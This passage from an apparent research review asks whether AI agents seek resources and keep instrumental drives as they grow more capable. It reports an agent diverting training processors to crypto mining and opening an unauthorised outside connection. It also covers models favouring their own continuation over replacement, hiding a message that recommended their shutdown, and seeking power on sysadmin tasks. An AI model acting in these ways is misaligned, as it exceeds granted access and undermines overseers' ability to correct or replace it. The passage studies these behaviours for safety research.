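An often-cited case of an AI agent taking resources happened during a training run rather than a designed experiment. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team linked to Alibaba trained ROME, an agent that writes and runs software. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the researchers traced it to times when the agent was running code. They found that the agent had diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining and opened a connection to an outside computer, though nobody had asked it to do either and its tasks didn't require it.

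The story reached the news in March 2026. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* noted that neither the team nor Alibaba had immediately responded to questions. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the incident to instrumental convergence. The researchers had called the behavior an "instrumental" side effect of training but didn't explain what the mining was supposed to achieve. Training scored the agent's software largely on whether it passed tests, and it's hard to see how cryptocurrency would have helped it pass.

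A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* quoted a different explanation from a social-media statement that they attributed to Alibaba. According to the statement, the model's task was to investigate unusually high processor use on a server, and it simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process to investigate. If so, the agent misunderstood its task and wasn't trying to acquire anything.

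According to the statement, everything also happened inside an isolated environment, but the paper describes real network traffic and diverted processors. Either the statement covers only one of several episodes, or one of the accounts is wrong. Another commenter pointed out that the paper discusses the incident in its section on preparing training data, so the agent responsible may have been one of the older models that produced ROME's training examples, rather than ROME itself.

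If the paper's account is right, this is the clearest case of an agent taking a resource that was useless for its task. It still wouldn't establish a drive to acquire resources, because intruders often mine cryptocurrency on hijacked servers, and a model could have learned the pattern from its training text. The agent's logs from before the mining began might show whether it was pursuing money, acting out a security incident or repeating a familiar sequence of commands.

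## Do learned drives fade as agents become more capable?

In experiments so far, language-model agents have rarely taken resources they couldn't use. More capable agents might do so even less often, because they can work out what a task needs and drop their stand-in values. Or they might keep those values because they still save effort. They might also lose any drive for resources but still gather them because they have worked out that resources help.

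### Why drives might fade

A stand-in value is useful only to an agent that can't easily calculate the real one. The simulated bird that valued novelty gained nothing from doing so once it could plan eight steps ahead, which was far enough to reach any worm in its world.

Similarly, when the assistant can reserve up to ten blocks of computing time, taking them all beats forecasting what a job needs only if the forecast uses up more than 5 points. In general, calculating beats relying on a stand-in when

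*n* × *c* < *g*

where *n* is the number of steps of thought the calculation takes, *c* is what each step uses up, and *g* is how much the calculation improves the decision. More capable agents have a lower *c*, and often a lower *n* for the same task.

### Why drives might last

People also give more capable agents harder jobs. If *c* halves and *n* doubles, the agent has no more reason to calculate than before. A harder job may also be worth more, which raises *g*. Drives should therefore last longest where jobs grow in complexity faster than in value.

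Quick responses also remain much cheaper than slow ones. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared the reasoning settings that developers offer for their models. On easy tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. In a long job, thinking at one step also uses up budget that later steps need. *PORA* (2026) describes a method for learning when long reasoning is worthwhile. On programming tasks, the method did at least as well as always reasoning at length, while using about half the tokens.

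A more capable model won't necessarily use its thinking where it helps most. Wang and colleagues compared models with nearly equal scores on a composite of more than 50 benchmarks. How far the models fell short of the best division of a shared budget differed by up to 60.6 percentage points.

Training may also leave an old rule in place because the rule does almost no harm during training. A more capable model could learn to recognize the cases where the rule fails, but if those cases are rare in training, learning them would barely improve its performance there.

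### Resource-seeking without a drive

A capable agent may find uses for resources that a weaker one would miss. Suppose the assistant realizes that it can use a spare block of computing time to run an extra test on its repairs, and that each test is worth 1.5 points. It can buy a block for 1 point, so it should buy one for every extra test it can think of. A weaker assistant that can't think of any should buy only the blocks the repair needs. An agent may therefore gather more resources as it becomes more capable, even as its learned drive to gather them disappears.

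Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by changing the agent's circumstances.

| Change | Drive fades | Drive lasts | Drive fades, but calculated gathering continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resource becomes useless | Stops gathering | Continues | Stops gathering |
| More computation per decision, resource useful | Gathers closer to what the job needs | Little change, or gathers more skilfully | Gathers more if it finds new uses |
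| More computation per decision, resource useless | Gathers none | Continues, unless the extra thought overrides the drive | Gathers none |
| Supply grows | No change | Takes more | Takes more only while the extra has a use |

How extra computation affects a lasting drive depends on how the agent stores the drive. If an agent seeks a resource on a quick impulse, time to think may let it notice that the resource is useless. But if the agent plans with a stored value for the resource, more planning will help it find more of the resource.

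### Instrumental behavior during training

Most studies that compare models measure deception, rule-breaking or resistance to replacement rather than hoarding, so they test these predictions only indirectly. One widely used test is InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios. He et al. (2025) introduced it to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than models tuned on human feedback. In one scenario, an AI system organizing a climate conference learns that influential skeptics plan to attend. The model being tested must say how it would respond, including any steps that people might not notice. Another model judges whether the answer shows instrumental behavior. The test's six categories include deception, hacking, avoiding shutdown and self-replication, but none covers gathering resources in general.

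Finished models trained in different ways usually have other differences too, such as size, age or developer, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) reduced this problem by testing one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. The table shows five of those points.

| Stage of training | Scenarios with instrumental behavior (of 76) |
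|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 19 (25.0%) |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 29 (38.2%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 (46.1%) |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 (22.4%) |
| Final model | 9 (11.8%) |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that these tasks give a model little incentive to acquire resources or preserve itself. If so, the later decline results from what the training rewarded rather than from greater capability.

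In a version with 32 billion parameters instead of seven billion, the rate of instrumental behavior fell from 35.5% after the imitation stage to 22.4% in the final model. The larger model had a higher rate than the smaller one at both stages, so greater size increased instrumental behavior while further training reduced it.

The peak at step 200 is uncertain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers there, compared with 88% for the final model. The researchers also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, so if training taught the model to reason at greater length, it may sometimes have reached the limit before proposing anything the judge could flag. Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that writes less about avoiding shutdown may only have become less likely to express such thoughts.

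### Model size and prompting

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) used the same scenarios to test two sizes of Qwen3. Each size came in three versions: a base model without further training, an "Instruct" version trained to follow instructions, and a "Thinking" version trained for longer reasoning. One version of the prompt included an extra sentence or two encouraging the model to protect its ability to finish the task. Another told it to be transparent and accept being overridden.

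| Model | Instrumental behavior when encouraged | When discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

Changing the prompt shifted the rate by 35 to 79 percentage points, while changing the model size shifted it by less than 10, and not always in the same direction. Hoscilowicz advises against reading much into differences of a few points. Some of the larger models' low rates also came from refusals to answer. Under discouraging prompts, the 30B Instruct and Thinking models refused about 20% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for the 4B versions.

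The experiment had no neutral prompt, so we can't tell from it what these models do by default. It does show that a prompt can easily change their answers, which is a reason to doubt that a high rate reflects a fixed drive.

### More thinking about the same decision

Changing how long a single model reasons is a cleaner test, because its training and developer stay the same. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) used this test for self-preservation. The researchers gave models benchmark scores for two AI systems and asked whether the newer system, which scored higher on average, should replace the older one. Each model answered once as the older system and once as the newer one, with the same scores both times. The researchers counted how often a model favored the system whose role it was playing in both answers.

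| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (low and high effort) | 69.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking off and on) | 85.6% | 41.6% |

At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b favored itself in 54.8% of scenarios. More thinking reduced the bias, but a good deal of it remained even at the highest setting.

Longer reasoning may also help a model notice that it is taking a test. Telling the Thinking version of Qwen3-30B that it was being evaluated reduced its rate from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the Instruct version's rate rose slightly. A model may also favor itself because it is playing the role in the prompt, without any lasting preference for its own survival.

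*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports contrary evidence. When asked whether it would object to being turned off, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more self-preservation after longer reasoning. However, the model often questioned whether this preference was real, and most of the related tests showed no clear trend. The paper also measured stated preferences, whereas Migliarini and colleagues asked models to make a decision.

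Economic games come closer to measuring whether reasoning makes models keep resources. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a game in which four players each start with 100 points and either keep them or put them in a shared pool, which is doubled and split equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, but everyone ends up with 200 if all four contribute. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning.

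Models newer than GPT-4o also tend to keep their points. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the eight newer models tested nearly always refused to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with a similar conflict. A player earns more by refusing, whatever the other player does.

This looks more like calculation than a drive. In preliminary trials, the reasoning model o1 contributed somewhat more often when players started with more points, which we wouldn't expect from a drive to keep points. But calculation didn't always earn the models more points. Over ten rounds, groups of four o1 models earned an average of 740 points, while groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932. The o1 models may have worked out what was best for one player in one round, but not how to do well together.

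### Comparing models from different developers

Comparisons across many models usually can't separate the effects of capability from those of training. In Migliarini and colleagues' results for 23 models, the correlation between self-preservation and scores on a difficult science test is only about −0.2. GPT-5.2 had a self-preservation rate of 61.3%, while the slightly weaker GPT-5.1 had a rate of 20.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%, but in another test it often agreed to be replaced by models with worse scores, so it may have learned to defer to challengers rather than judge them impartially.

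Developers' choices can greatly affect how much a model cooperates. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers. In the same ten-round game, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer helped predict its cooperation rate.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tests which features of a situation lead models to misbehave. It uses 11 situations where a model could act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. The study varied 12 features of each situation, including whether the act would achieve its purpose, and collected 628,653 responses from 23 models.

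If capable models calculate more, this last feature should matter more to them. But it had only a small effect, and Järviniemi and colleagues found no clear trend with capability in how strongly strategic features as a group influenced behavior. By contrast, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found a clear drop when they made an unofficial route useless. The results may differ because Järviniemi and colleagues' clues about whether an act would work were often subtle, so models may have missed them.

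More capable models responded more strongly when their goals conflicted with people's. The effect was especially large for the Claude 4.5 models, but in one situation they often asked the user for clarification instead of sending a requested email, which may have been caution rather than resistance.

The effects of capability and developer were also hard to separate in this study. When the researchers sorted the models into four groups by capability, all three Meta models were in the weakest group and all three Google models were in the next. The strongest group contained only Anthropic and OpenAI models. A trend across the groups could therefore come from differences between developers.

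*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measured resource-taking more directly. Seven models managed a Linux computer through 2,800 tasks, and a judge model looked for actions that went beyond what each task required. After human checks, the models' rates of power-seeking ranged from 0% to 5.6%. The study included two models each from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the stronger model had the higher rate in all three pairs. But the stronger model's separate score for acquiring resources was lower in two pairs, and both models scored close to zero in the third. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's high overall rate came from starting tasks that nobody had assigned yet, which Azarm and colleagues attribute to hallucination.

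Power-seeking was also more common on harder tasks, occurring in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. This fits the idea that agents fall back on shortcuts when a task is difficult for them. But the longer tasks also gave the agents at least three times as many turns in which to do something the judge would flag.

*SysAdmin* ran each model at its developer's default reasoning level, so reasoning effort also varied by developer. Azarm and colleagues plan to vary it separately. To test for a fading drive, researchers would also need to make the resource useful in some runs and useless in others. They would need many runs, because the behavior is rare. If an agent took useless resources in 5% of runs at low effort and 2.5% at high effort, detecting the difference reliably would take about 900 runs at each level. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used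 210 per condition, less than a quarter of that number.
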